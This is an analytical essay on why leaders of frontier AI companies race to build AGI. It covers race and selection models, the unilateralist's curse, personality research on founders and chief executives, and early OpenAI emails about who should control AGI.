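Executives have been fighting over the possibility of dangerous AI for a decade or more, as NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) points out, so the fear was not invented to justify the current race. But some of the reasons given for building AI are newer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI researchers, when asked why they are building it, now say that China would otherwise do it first, and that people didn't say this when OpenAI began. A reason that someone gives years after making a decision can't have caused it, though it may explain why they carry on.

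### What sincere distrust can do

The model by Armstrong and colleagues can also show how much harm sincere distrust could do. A leader with an enmity of 0 wants only to avoid a disaster. If he believes that his one rival takes no precautions, and μ is 1, then he expects that taking full precautions himself would mean certain defeat and certain disaster. His best choice is to cut his own safety to one third, which lowers the chance of disaster he expects from 100% to 93%.

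Suppose he is wrong and the rival is taking full precautions. Cutting corners makes him almost certain to win, but the chance of disaster is about 63%. It would have been zero if he had trusted the rival. He doesn't want power or like taking risks, so the harm in this example comes entirely from his false belief.

This is why the accuracy of the leaders' beliefs about one another matters more than their sincerity. Szilard feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but Germany was not close to building one, and the American project continued after Germany surrendered. A leader who says his rivals are reckless should be able to point to things they have done that his own company would not do. Competitors may know things about each other that outsiders don't, and their distrust may be justified in some cases but not others.

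### The case for bold founders and many rivals

Some people accept that AI leaders are bold and competitive but don't see that as a problem. Mallaby argues that humans would still be living in caves if nobody had accepted technological risk. If AI really can cure cancer, a founder who delays the cure by five years out of caution also causes deaths, even though nobody would call him reckless.

Cowen would prefer the companies, including Meta and Google, to roughly tie for first place. He sees "a lot of ego" in the industry but trusts competition to keep it in check, as Adam Smith did with merchants. On this view, the leaders' distrust of one another is useful because it gives each a reason to expose the others' failings and stop them from gaining too much power. The leader of a single project far ahead of the others would face much greater temptation.

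In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a near-tie is also the most dangerous situation when teams know one another's capabilities, because the leading team takes no precautions if it has no advantage to protect. They suggest encouraging teams to merge. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has a similar result: when more developers share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes into speed, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Mallaby, though sympathetic to risk-takers, doesn't think the market will provide enough safety either. Google has a private interest in keeping its customers safe, but much of the damage from an attack on infrastructure would fall on other people. He would consider requiring companies to spend perhaps 20% of the cost of each training run on safety research.

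Cowen is mostly concerned with who ends up with power, while the models are about accidents. Having several equal rivals probably makes it harder for one person to dominate, but it probably also makes an accident more likely. Someone who fears an ambitious chief executive more than a misaligned AI could reasonably prefer equal rivals.

### What each explanation leaves out

Competitive pressure cannot explain why anyone entered the race. Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given, but every frontier AI company exists because somebody decided to start it or to direct an existing company toward AGI. In their model, with enmity at 1, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67% for everyone, including itself. A person who believed this and wanted only to avoid disaster would stay out unless they expected to be much safer than the existing teams. Pressure may be a good explanation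 for why Amodei cannot easily slow down now, but it doesn't explain why he started Anthropic in 2021, when he could have gone back to academic research.

Sincere conviction does explain why founders enter the race, but the race can also select for that conviction. If Mallaby is right about the pattern, people founded new companies because they distrusted the existing ones, while those who trusted them had no reason to. After a few rounds of this, the industry would be full of leaders who trust only themselves, even if none of them lied about their motives or wanted power for its own sake. Cowen's account of what the leaders believe is therefore compatible with much of what the critics say about selection, and he disagrees with them mainly about whether it should worry anyone.

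Conviction can also turn into a desire for control. Ngo warns that people who think it is their job to make sure AI goes well will be drawn towards controlling others, because anyone they don't control might ruin the plan. He also expects that as the stakes rise, more people who are extremely good at power struggles will get involved. If he is right, such people may later want to run the companies that sincere founders built.

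### Where the three views part

The explanations make different predictions about what leaders will do when holding power and serving the cause come apart:

| Point in dispute | If the race selects people who want control | If pressure explains the conduct | If conviction explains it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why they entered | They wanted to be in charge | No prediction | They distrusted the existing developers | What founders wrote before they started, including their emails |
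| Personal control | They fight for it even against people who share their aims | They accept whatever terms let the company compete | They would hand it to someone they trusted | Disputes among co-founders and with boards |
| A rival proves trustworthy | They still want to win | They keep racing unless the rival slows too | They ease off, or help the rival | Responses to offers to merge or cooperate |
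| Limits that bind everyone | They resist those that reduce their own power | They welcome them if they can check that rivals comply | They welcome them if the limits stop the reckless | What leaders gave up in 2026, when several called for a slowdown |
| A new chief executive | Conduct changes if the successor comes from outside the contest | Conduct stays the same | Conduct changes if the successor trusts the rivals | Changes of leadership |

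Spending on computing power is less useful for this purpose, because a leader needs more chips whether he wants control, fears falling behind, or thinks that only his company can be trusted with AGI. Cowen calls this spending "the real variable to watch" and notes that the companies kept investing at a growing pace while their leaders talked about a pause. This shows that the talk had not yet changed what the companies were doing.

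## How a contest can favour bold and overconfident people without anyone choosing them

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, every team has the same preferences, so it can't show which kinds of people tend to win. Other models start with people who differ and work out how competition changes the mix. Most of these models are about ordinary companies or public policy, but the same arithmetic applies to AI. It shows how optimists and risk-takers can end up in charge even if nobody wants leaders like that.

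### Who enters

Suppose that 20 people could each start a company to build AGI, and all of them care only about the common good. Starting such a company would do harm, with a value of −1, but none of them knows this. Each estimates the value, with a normally distributed (bell-shaped) error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose estimate is above zero starts a company.

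A person enters only if his error is more than +1. Errors are normally distributed, so each person has an 84.1% chance of staying out. The chance that all 20 stay out is 0.841^20, or about 3%, so there is a 97% chance that at least one enters. On average, about three do. The average entrant thinks his company is worth about +0.5, an overestimate of 1.5.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *V* is the true value, *N* the number of people and *F*(*x*) the chance that an error is below *x*, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. With only four people and a true value of −1, that chance is about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish and the estimates have no general bias towards optimism, so the process selects people for their errors rather than for a love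 of power.

The curse selects strongly for error only when entering is harmful. If the true value were +1, somebody would almost certainly enter, but the average entrant would overestimate the value by only about 0.3. We can therefore use the curse to estimate how wrong the founders of AI companies probably were if starting them was a mistake, but we can't use it to prove that it was a mistake.

The model also assumes that people make their errors independently, but many of the founders had read the same arguments and knew one another. If all 20 people made exactly the same error, the chance that anyone entered would be 16%, the same as for one person.

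Another assumption is that the project's value doesn't depend on who undertakes it, but the later founders thought it did. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they had to judge whether adding a company run by them would make things safer. People can get this wrong too. If 20 people consider joining the race and each would make it more dangerous, the ones who join will tend to be those who most overrate their advantage over the existing companies.

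Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had to make a similar judgement. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

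People who know about the curse can correct for it by acting only on a higher estimate. In one of the paper's examples, each of four people should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1. If the true value is −1, this cuts the chance that anyone goes ahead from about 50% to 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore objects to treating the curse as something that affects everyone. If other well-informed people had considered starting an AI company and decided not to, a founder who reasoned this way would take that as evidence against starting one.

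Some evidence suggests that optimists enter the field more often. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares old predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The median AGI researcher expected it about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher who didn't work on AGI. AI Impacts concedes that the AGI researchers may have known more, and people who expect AI soon don't necessarily expect it to be safe.

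The size of the top prize may also attract a particular kind of person. In *Career Lotto*, Grove, Jetter and Papps (2018) studied teenagers who might have become professional tennis players and found that lopsided prize money attracted them, regardless of its average or spread. They estimated that without the lopsidedness, boys would have been 23% less likely to enter, and girls 5%.

Acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, admit that their advice to hold back would seem to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. If AGI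 also turns out well, its founders' boldness will have made up for other people's excessive caution.

People who stay out of the contest also tend to lose their say in it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who could undertake a risky project vote on it first, but they note that this vote excludes anyone who thought the project was a bad idea and so never developed the ability to undertake it. A vote among the heads of the five frontier companies on whether to build AGI would have this flaw.

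### Who survives

In a hypothetical group of 100 leaders, 90 are careful and 10 are bold. The careful leaders' results average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The bold leaders' results have a lower average, −0.5, but a standard deviation of 2. Investors can't tell who is bold, and back everyone whose result exceeds a set threshold.

If the bar is 3, a careful leader has to do 3 standard deviations better than his average, which happens 0.135% of the time. Among 90 careful leaders, the expected number of winners is 90 × 0.00135, or 0.12. A bold leader has to do only (3 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.75 standard deviations better than his average, which happens 4% of the time. Among 10 bold leaders, the expected number of winners is 10 × 0.04, or 0.40. The bold therefore make up 0.40 / 0.52, or 77%, of the expected winners.

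If the bar is 1, there are 90 × 0.159 = 14.3 careful winners and 10 × 0.227 = 2.3 bold ones, so the bold share of winners falls to 14%.

| Bar | Careful winners expected | Bold winners expected | Share who are bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 8% |
| 1 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 14% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 77% |

The leaders are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from how top-heavy the contest is. Bold leaders also produce about 90% of the results below −3, but someone who studied only the winners would not see those results.

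The returns from investing in start-ups come mostly from a few companies. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, report that the top 0.5% of the companies Y Combinator has funded account for more than two thirds of the total market value. An investor who needs one of those companies needs one that will be worth more than 99.5% of the others.

The number of rivals also matters if only the best finisher wins. *Exploration and exploitation* (March, 1991) showed that against a single rival, more variable performance gives no advantage by itself, and the competitor with the better average is more likely to win. Variability matters more as the number of rivals grows, and with infinitely many rivals the average becomes irrelevant. One of the bold leaders above would beat a single careful rival only 41% of the time. He would come first about 24% of the time against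 four careful rivals and about 13% of the time against twenty, compared with 20% and less than 5% if every competitor had an equal chance.

A contest among five frontier companies would therefore give boldness only a small advantage. But the contest to reach the frontier was much larger, because it included everyone who tried to build a leading AI company.

So far this section has treated boldness as a fixed trait, but people can also choose how much to gamble. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) models identical contestants who choose how widely their results will vary without changing their average. They gamble most when the winner takes everything and least when everyone except the worst finisher gets the same prize. They also gamble more when more contestants compete for the same number of prizes. People in a laboratory experiment behaved largely as the model predicted.

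A top-heavy contest favours people who are already inclined to gamble, but it also gives other people an incentive to gamble. This incentive effect makes selection harder to detect, because an outsider who sees a reckless winner can't tell whether that person was already inclined to gamble or did so because of the contest.

### Who gets promoted

The same arithmetic applies inside a company when several managers compete for the top job. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models a board that promotes a manager on the basis of results. An overconfident manager underestimates risk and takes bigger gambles than he realises, which makes him more likely than a rational manager to produce the best result. Suppose ten managers have the same average result, but one manager's results vary twice as widely as the others'. That manager will come top about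 24% of the time instead of 10%.

The board in Goel and Thakor's model can gain from appointing an overconfident chief executive. A chief executive who dislikes risk may turn down good projects, and some overconfidence offsets this, which raises the company's value. Too much overconfidence lowers it. Overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information, which would be especially bad in someone responsible for a poorly understood technology.

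Weak boards may promote overconfident people because they mistake luck for skill. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) suggests this explanation, having found that overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executive where board members were busy or entrenched. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* found a disproportionate number of overconfident chief executives in innovative industries.

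All this applies more to future AI leaders than to the five current ones. The current leaders are founders who didn't rise through a promotion contest among managers, though their successors might.

A board or investor who wants skill should be wary of the most spectacular results. If the leaders who cleared the bar in the earlier example all tried again, those who cleared a bar of 1 would average about −0.07, and those who cleared a bar of 3 about −0.38. The second group had better results the first time, but a larger share of them are gamblers.

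In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, and *A normative theory of luck* (2023) summarises their work. In their model, success depends partly on merit and partly on how strongly early luck leads to further success, for example through word of mouth. If people differ much more in this effect than in merit, those at the very top are mostly people whose early luck snowballed, while those just below them have more merit on average.

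Liu later found this pattern among 8,297 acts in the American music charts. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about number 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single.

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) found that whether time weeds out people who succeeded through luck depends on whether luck lasts. The paper simulated 50 companies, each with an equal chance of high or low skill, and replaced the worst-performing 10% with new ones in every period.

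When each company got a new random draw of luck every period, the share of skilled companies kept rising. When each company kept the luck it started with, and a few had enormous amounts of it, the share rose at first but then fell back almost to 50%, because by then only the extraordinarily lucky companies could survive.

Each new release tests an AI company's ability to build good models, because it has to compete with other companies' models. Google, for example, fell behind and then recovered. So a leader who has stayed near the front for several years probably does run a company that is good at building AI. But his judgement about catastrophic risk hasn't been tested in this way. If he has been taking a 5% risk of disaster every year, there is still a 77% chance that nothing has happened after five years, and in that case his record will look the same as a careful leader's.

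Imitation can spread the habits of people who were merely lucky. *Success Visibility and the Evolution of Risk-Taking Cultures* describes an experiment in which the top performers had made risky investments and got lucky. When the researchers drew attention to them, risky choices spread quickly through the group.

### When selection weakens or reverses

A reputation for safety could outweigh the advantage of boldness if it attracted enough staff or customers. If it raised every careful leader's average by one standard deviation, the bold would make up 16% of the expected winners with a bar of 3, instead of 77%. If it raised that average by half a standard deviation, they would make up 42%.

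Anthropic's success with investors suggests that this can happen to some degree in frontier AI. But customers and employees can reward only the care they can see. They will notice a model that gives away private data much sooner than a decision to accept a small chance of catastrophe. A leader who seems careful also gets the advantage, whether or not he is careful.

Recklessness gives leaders less of an advantage if it ruins their companies before they can win. Suppose that a leader must first get through five rounds without a result below −2. A careful leader does so 89% of the time and a bold one 28% of the time. If winning then requires a final result above 3, bold leaders make up 51% of the expected winners after five rounds, but 24% after ten. March likewise argues that variability helps a competitor finish near the top but hurts one who is trying to avoid finishing near the bottom.

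This doesn't fit frontier AI well. Musk's wealth and Google's profits have protected their AI companies when they fell behind. The disaster that critics fear most would destroy the careful companies along with the reckless one, so it couldn't raise the share of careful leaders. A smaller accident might, if customers or governments punished only the company responsible.

Owners could also refuse to appoint reckless leaders, or dismiss them. In Goel and Thakor's model, the board fires chief executives who are far too confident or far too timid, so those who keep the job are only moderately overconfident. But owners need the power to do this. Musk and Zuckerberg control their own companies. At Anthropic and OpenAI, much depends on whether the board could enforce a dismissal. Hassabis is probably the easiest of the five to replace, because he runs part of a larger company and has a boss.

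Of these limits on selection, a reputation for safety seems to work best in frontier AI, though it works only on visible risks. Among companies already at the frontier, the rewards have also probably become less concentrated on the leader, since several can stay close to the top and keep raising money without being the best. A founder with no product had to do more to win his first large investment, so selection for boldness was probably strongest at that stage. Musk and Zuckerberg were already rich, so they never needed such an investment to get into AI.

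### Where a power motive would have to come from

These models explain why leaders would be optimistic, lucky or willing to gamble, but not why they would want control. Someone could be all of these and still hand over the company without much regret. To explain a power motive as well, one has to assume that it goes along with something the contest rewards.

People who want control may try harder to get the top job, and they may also be more prone to wishful thinking. Suppose that 4 of the 20 potential founders want control, and that this makes each of them overestimate the value of entering by an extra 1. Each of them has a 50% chance of entering, compared with 16% for each of the others. On average, 2 people who want control and 2.5 who don't will enter, so people who want control make up 20% of the pool but 44% of the entrants. Without the extra error, they would make up 20% of both.

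## Whether founders and chief executives differ from other people in these traits

The 44% in the last example depends on the assumption that people who want control overrate their prospects by one standard deviation more than others do. An experiment with student volunteers comes close to testing this. Larger studies of entrepreneurs and executives provide evidence about risk-taking, charisma and ruthlessness, but none examines the leaders of AI companies separately.

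### People who want to be in charge

For *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues brought 555 people, mostly students, into a laboratory at the University of Essex and put them in teams of three. Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was its lowest result across the three types. One member, the manager, assigned the work, tracked progress and encouraged the others. Each manager led up to four different teams in turn.

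Before the teams met, everyone rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be the manager, knowing that managers and workers would earn the same on average. The researchers gave the job to the people who wanted it most in about half the sessions and chose managers by lottery in the rest.

After the last round, the managers rated their own performance against their peers', and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each manager had actually helped the teams. Managers who had wanted the job overrated themselves more than those who had not, by 0.41 standard deviations. The average manager who had wanted the job was therefore more overconfident than about two thirds of those who had not. Everyone in the comparison had been a manager, so holding the position can't explain the difference.

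In the example of the 20 potential founders, using 0.41 standard deviations instead of a full one lowers the share of entrants who want control from 44% to about 30%, which is still more than their share of the pool. This estimate is rough, because overrating one's performance in a puzzle contest differs from overrating the good that an AGI company would do. The overconfidence analysis was also exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be.

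The people who wanted to manage also described themselves as more willing to take risks, but the link was weak. Someone one standard deviation above average in willingness to take risks rated the job 0.42 points higher on the ten-point scale, on which ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points. Extraversion had a similar effect, at 0.49 points. Men who were less agreeable than average wanted the job somewhat more, but women showed no such pattern.

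A desire for control, a liking for risk and overconfidence tended to occur in the same people, as the critics' argument requires, but the association was weak. Many people who wanted to be in charge were cautious, and many risk-takers were content to let others lead.

Wanting the job also didn't predict doing it well. Teams led by volunteers scored about 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, which puts the typical volunteer's team at about the 45th percentile of the lottery group. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of 0.27 standard deviations to a gain of 0.02. Volunteers may have done worse because they misjudged their own social skills. Those who rated their people skills more highly tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

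Leader emergence (who comes to be seen as, or appointed, leader) can therefore favour people who do not lead especially well. But employers seem to notice some skill. Weidmann and colleagues used LinkedIn to trace the later careers of 73 managers from their laboratory study. Those who had managed one standard deviation better in the laboratory had received 0.16 more promotions a year, where the average was 0.25 a year.

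Founders resemble the volunteers more than the lottery winners, because nobody appoints them. But investors and employees can decline to back a founder, whereas the volunteers' teammates had no say. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who tries to start a company than about who succeeds.

### Whether entrepreneurs like risk

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* reports an experiment with 2,288 entrepreneurs, managers and employees. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less averse to risk than the other two groups did, which matches their reputation. When their choices affected how much money they received, however, they were less averse to losses than the others but did not differ measurably in their aversion to risk or to ambiguity, where the odds are unknown.

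The entrepreneurs did not stand out in risk aversion, which leads people to prefer a sure £50 to a coin toss for £100 or nothing, or in ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. They did show less loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A very loss-averse person would turn down a coin toss that could win them £150 or cost them £100.

This gives some support to the critics' claim that AI leaders will accept a chance of a very large loss, since loss aversion is the attitude closest to that. But nobody knows the odds that AGI will cause a catastrophe, so anyone who builds it must also tolerate ambiguity. Entrepreneurs were no more tolerant of ambiguity than managers. Experimenters also can't ask people to gamble with a fortune, let alone with other people's lives.

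The gap between what entrepreneurs said and what they chose is a reason to be careful with AI leaders' self-descriptions. Founders may call themselves risk-takers because people expect it of them. Someone who says he would rather help develop a dangerous technology than watch from outside may mean it, but the remark is weaker evidence than a choice that required a sacrifice.

Earlier questionnaire studies of entrepreneurs and risk reached conflicting conclusions, partly because researchers disagreed about who counts as an entrepreneur. People who start a business to make it grow tend to report a greater taste for risk than managers do, while people who mainly want an income for their families report about the same taste as managers. The founders of frontier AI companies belong to the first group, so an average that includes the second will understate how much founders of their kind like risk.

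*A Meta‐Analysis of Achievement Motivation Differences between Entrepreneurs and Managers* (Stewart and Roth, 2007) combined earlier studies and found that entrepreneurs had stronger achievement motivation than managers. The size of the difference depended partly on what the entrepreneurs wanted from their businesses and on whether the samples came from the United States.

Achievement motivation is a desire to do difficult things well. It can look like a power motive from outside, because someone who badly wants to work out how to build AGI and someone who badly wants to control it would both refuse to hand the project to a slower team. Psychologists have traditionally expected people with strong achievement motivation to choose moderately difficult challenges and take moderate risks. The finding that founders are unusually driven therefore doesn't show that they want control or are reckless.

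### Who becomes a chief executive

Some of the most detailed evidence about executives comes from job interviews. *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2016) analysed 2,603 assessments of candidates for senior posts, mostly at companies owned by private equity or venture capital funds. It was an early version of a study published in 2021. A consulting firm had interviewed each candidate for four hours about their whole life and career, then graded them on 30 characteristics.

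Many of these grades were correlated, so Kaplan and Sorensen reduced them to four dimensions. One is general ability, and the other three are trade-offs. For example, candidates at one end of the "execution" dimension were fast, aggressive and persistent, while those at the other end were respectful, good at listening and open to criticism.

The table shows how far each group was from the average of all candidates, in standard deviations. A positive number means more of the quality named first.

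| Dimension | Candidates for chief executive | Those who got the job | Candidates for finance chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | +0.14 | +0.19 | −0.32 |
| Execution rather than interpersonal skill | +0.13 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| Charisma rather than analysis | +0.21 | +0.29 | −0.49 |
| Strategy rather than detail | +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.17 |

These differences are small. The average candidate for chief executive was more charismatic than about 58% of all the candidates. The gap between chief executives and finance chiefs is larger, at about 0.7 standard deviations for charisma, partly because finance chiefs are less charismatic than the average candidate.

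The execution dimension comes closest to the domineering style critics have in mind. Candidates for chief executive leaned towards it, but boards and investors preferred the more interpersonal among them. Kaplan and Sorensen estimate that a candidate one standard deviation more interpersonal was about 18% more likely to get the job. As a result, the people who became chief executives were only slightly more forceful than the average candidate for any senior post.

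Kaplan and Sorensen's earlier research had linked execution skill to success, so they suspect that boards give interpersonal skill too much weight. The boards' preference limits selection for forcefulness, but founders become chief executives without having to impress a board with their interpersonal skill.

Kaplan and Sorensen also had research assistants read the interview reports and judge whether each candidate seemed to be a risk taker. They classified 64% of the candidates for chief executive as risk takers, compared with 58% of all candidates and 49% of candidates for finance chief. Candidates for chief executive who were classified this way were more likely to be hired, especially if they came from outside the company.

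The assistants identified 70% of candidates to run companies funded by venture capitalists as risk takers, compared with 62% at companies owned by private equity funds and 72% at public companies. The last figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points, because there were only 36 candidates for chief executive at public companies. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that venture capitalists favour risk takers much more than stock market investors do. It also covers only people whom investors considered for an existing company, and an investor might want something different in a founder.

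The sample included only 33 founders, but they scored extremely high on charisma. This fits the view that founders have to persuade people to give them money and work for them before they have much to show. The scores don't show whether the more charismatic founders wanted more power.

The qualities that ordinary companies look for in a chief executive can also change within two decades. *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) extended the data to 4,939 assessments made between 2000 and 2019. It found that chief executives hired from 2009 onwards were less charismatic, more analytical and more focused on detail than those hired before. The qualities sought in an industry as young as frontier AI probably differ at least somewhat from those sought in ordinary companies.

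### Evidence from before anyone had power

Interviews with middle-aged executives can't show whether they were always forceful or became so in senior jobs. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) avoids this problem by using tests that the Swedish military gave to almost every man in the country at about age 18. It covers 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010.

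The tests covered cognitive ability, height and what economists call non-cognitive ability. Psychologists assessed non-cognitive ability in an interview, giving higher scores to men who were outgoing, independent, persistent and emotionally stable, who showed initiative, and who were willing to take responsibility.

Chief executives already differed from other men before they led companies. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored higher than 92% of men in non-cognitive ability and 83% in cognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. In a weighted combination of the three traits, he was in the top 5%. The heads of small companies were much closer to average, scoring about half a standard deviation above the average man in each kind of ability.

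This is good evidence of a selection effect, because running a company cannot have changed the results of a test taken years earlier. But the test measured ability and temperament, and a man who badly wanted power could have scored high or low. The psychologists did not count a strong desire for military service in a man's favor, and it could lower his score.

For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in lower management had a combination of traits at least as good as that of the median large-company chief executive. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for getting the job. Luck, connections or a stronger desire for the job could explain why so few of the men with these traits became chief executives, but the study cannot show how much each mattered.

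Founders scored, on average, 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower than the chief executives of companies without family ownership. However, most of the companies in the study were small, and the founders still ran family firms, so they are a poor guide to someone who starts a company that needs billions of dollars in computing power.

### Whether ruthless people rise faster

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, tested the common belief that selfish and aggressive people rise because they are willing to do things that others aren't. They studied two groups of Americans, one of 457 and one of 214, who had all taken a personality test as students. About 14 years later, the researchers measured each person's power at work, based on their rank and their influence over decisions. In the larger group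 they also counted control over subordinates, and in the smaller group colleagues also rated the person's influence.

People who had been more disagreeable as students did not end up with noticeably more power. A person one standard deviation more disagreeable than average had 0.045 standard deviations more power in the larger group and 0.02 more in the smaller one. Both results are compatible with no effect. Disagreeableness did not clearly help even in organisations that people described as harsh and selfish.

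Extraverts, by contrast, did gain power. In both groups, people one standard deviation more extraverted had, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation more power. This means about 58% of people with above-average extraversion would have above-average power, compared with 42% of the rest.

The smaller group helps explain the difference. Participants and their colleagues described how each participant behaved at work, and the researchers calculated how strongly each kind of behaviour correlated with power and with the earlier test results. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link.

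| Behaviour at work | Link with power | Link with earlier disagreeableness | Link with earlier extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Building alliances and using influence | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Being generous and caring | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

People who intimidated others tended to have more power, and so did people who were generous. Disagreeable people were more intimidating but less generous, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Extraverts did more of all the things associated with having power.

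Building alliances had the strongest link with power, which fits Sutskever's view of who ends up in charge. But the link appeared in ordinary workplaces, with no race to build AGI. The people who built alliances were also no more disagreeable than others, so skill at office politics isn't a sign of bad character. The researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, so the link may partly reflect powerful people finding it easier to make allies.

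Evidence from Britain also counts against the idea that chief executives are mostly ruthless. Kaplan and Sorensen cite research by Palaiou and Furnham that compared the personality scores of 138 chief executives with those of almost 8,000 other employees. The chief executives were more agreeable, extraverted and conscientious, and less prone to anxiety and other negative feelings. The scores were self-reported, however, and the chief executives may have flattered themselves because they had reputations to protect.

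Extraversion is therefore the trait with the most consistent link to reaching the top, although it hardly features in the critics' argument. It has some connection with the desire to influence others, because psychologists count assertiveness as part of it, but someone can be talkative, energetic and assertive without needing to be in control. To learn whether people with a strong power motive rise faster, researchers would have to measure that motive separately at the start of people's careers, as Anderson and colleagues did with disagreeableness.

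The study has two limits that matter for AI companies. First, it measured how people gained power. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether being disagreeable helps people keep it, and several of the fights over AI companies were about keeping control. Second, the larger group excluded people who worked for themselves or in organisations with fewer than five employees, so it left out founders who were just starting.

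Narcissism could work differently from general disagreeableness, because a grandiose person can also be charming. Cragun, Olsen and Wright (2019), in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, reviewed research on narcissistic chief executives and found mixed results, which may depend on how researchers measured the trait. They suggest studying the supply of narcissistic leaders separately from the demand for them.

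Narcissists might be common among founders because they are keen to start companies, or because investors and employees like them. In the first case, more careful investors could reduce the number who come to lead AI companies. But if investors are drawn to narcissists, more competition among investors could increase that number.

### From ordinary companies to frontier AI

Even if average effects are small in ordinary workplaces, differences at the very top could still be large. Suppose that personality and power both follow a bell curve, and that they are related among the most powerful 1 in 10,000 people as they are among Anderson and colleagues' participants. People in this group have about 4 standard deviations more power than average. Multiplying that number by the correlation between a trait and power gives how much they differ in the trait.

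The link between extraversion and power is about 0.25, so the most powerful people would be about one standard deviation more extraverted than average. For disagreeableness, the larger group gives an estimate of 0.045, which implies a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. But the data from that group are compatible with anything from a slightly negative link, which would make the most powerful people slightly less disagreeable than average, to a link of 0.14, which would make them about 0.55 standard deviations more disagreeable.

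So an advantage too weak to notice among ordinary employees could still visibly affect who reaches the top. This is a reason not to treat the study as proof that ruthless people have no advantage in the AI industry, but it is not evidence that they do. The same pattern may not continue to the extreme, and hardly anyone in the study was near the top of a giant company.

Even a strong tendency in a group is weak evidence about any one member. If the most powerful people were a full standard deviation more extraverted than average, about 15% of them would still be less extraverted than the average person. Knowing that someone runs a frontier AI company would justify a guess about his personality, but a few good observations of his behavior should count for much more.

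The studies of hired executives apply more to the founders' eventual successors than to the founders. If AI companies' boards share the preference for interpersonal skill that Kaplan and Sorensen found, their next leaders could be easier to get along with than the founders, but only if each board is independent of the founder it is replacing.

The size of the difference also depends on the comparison group. Large-company chief executives in Sweden differed a great deal from the average man, but in another study, candidates for chief executive differed only slightly from candidates for other senior jobs. The studies measured different things, so we can't compare their numbers exactly. But differences usually shrink when researchers compare leaders with people who were selected in many of the same ways. The gap between AI leaders and other technology founders may therefore be small, since many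 of those founders are probably charismatic, driven and overconfident too.

If that gap were 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need personality scores for nearly 200 leaders of frontier AI companies to detect it reliably. The charisma gap between candidates for chief executive and all candidates is about that size.

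## What the dispute over control of OpenAI shows, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders spent much of 2017 arguing about who should run the company and how much power that person should have over AGI. The private messages and notes that came out through Musk's 2024 lawsuit give a rare view of how several of today's leaders treated one another when OpenAI had about 55 employees.

### Someone other than Google

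On 25 May 2015 Altman, then running Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails from court papers and OpenAI's posts.

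In his email to Musk, Altman argued that nobody could prevent AGI, so it mattered who built it first. He did not ask to be in charge. But he wanted Musk's support and would naturally have chosen reasons that appealed to Musk, so the email is imperfect evidence of Altman's own motives.

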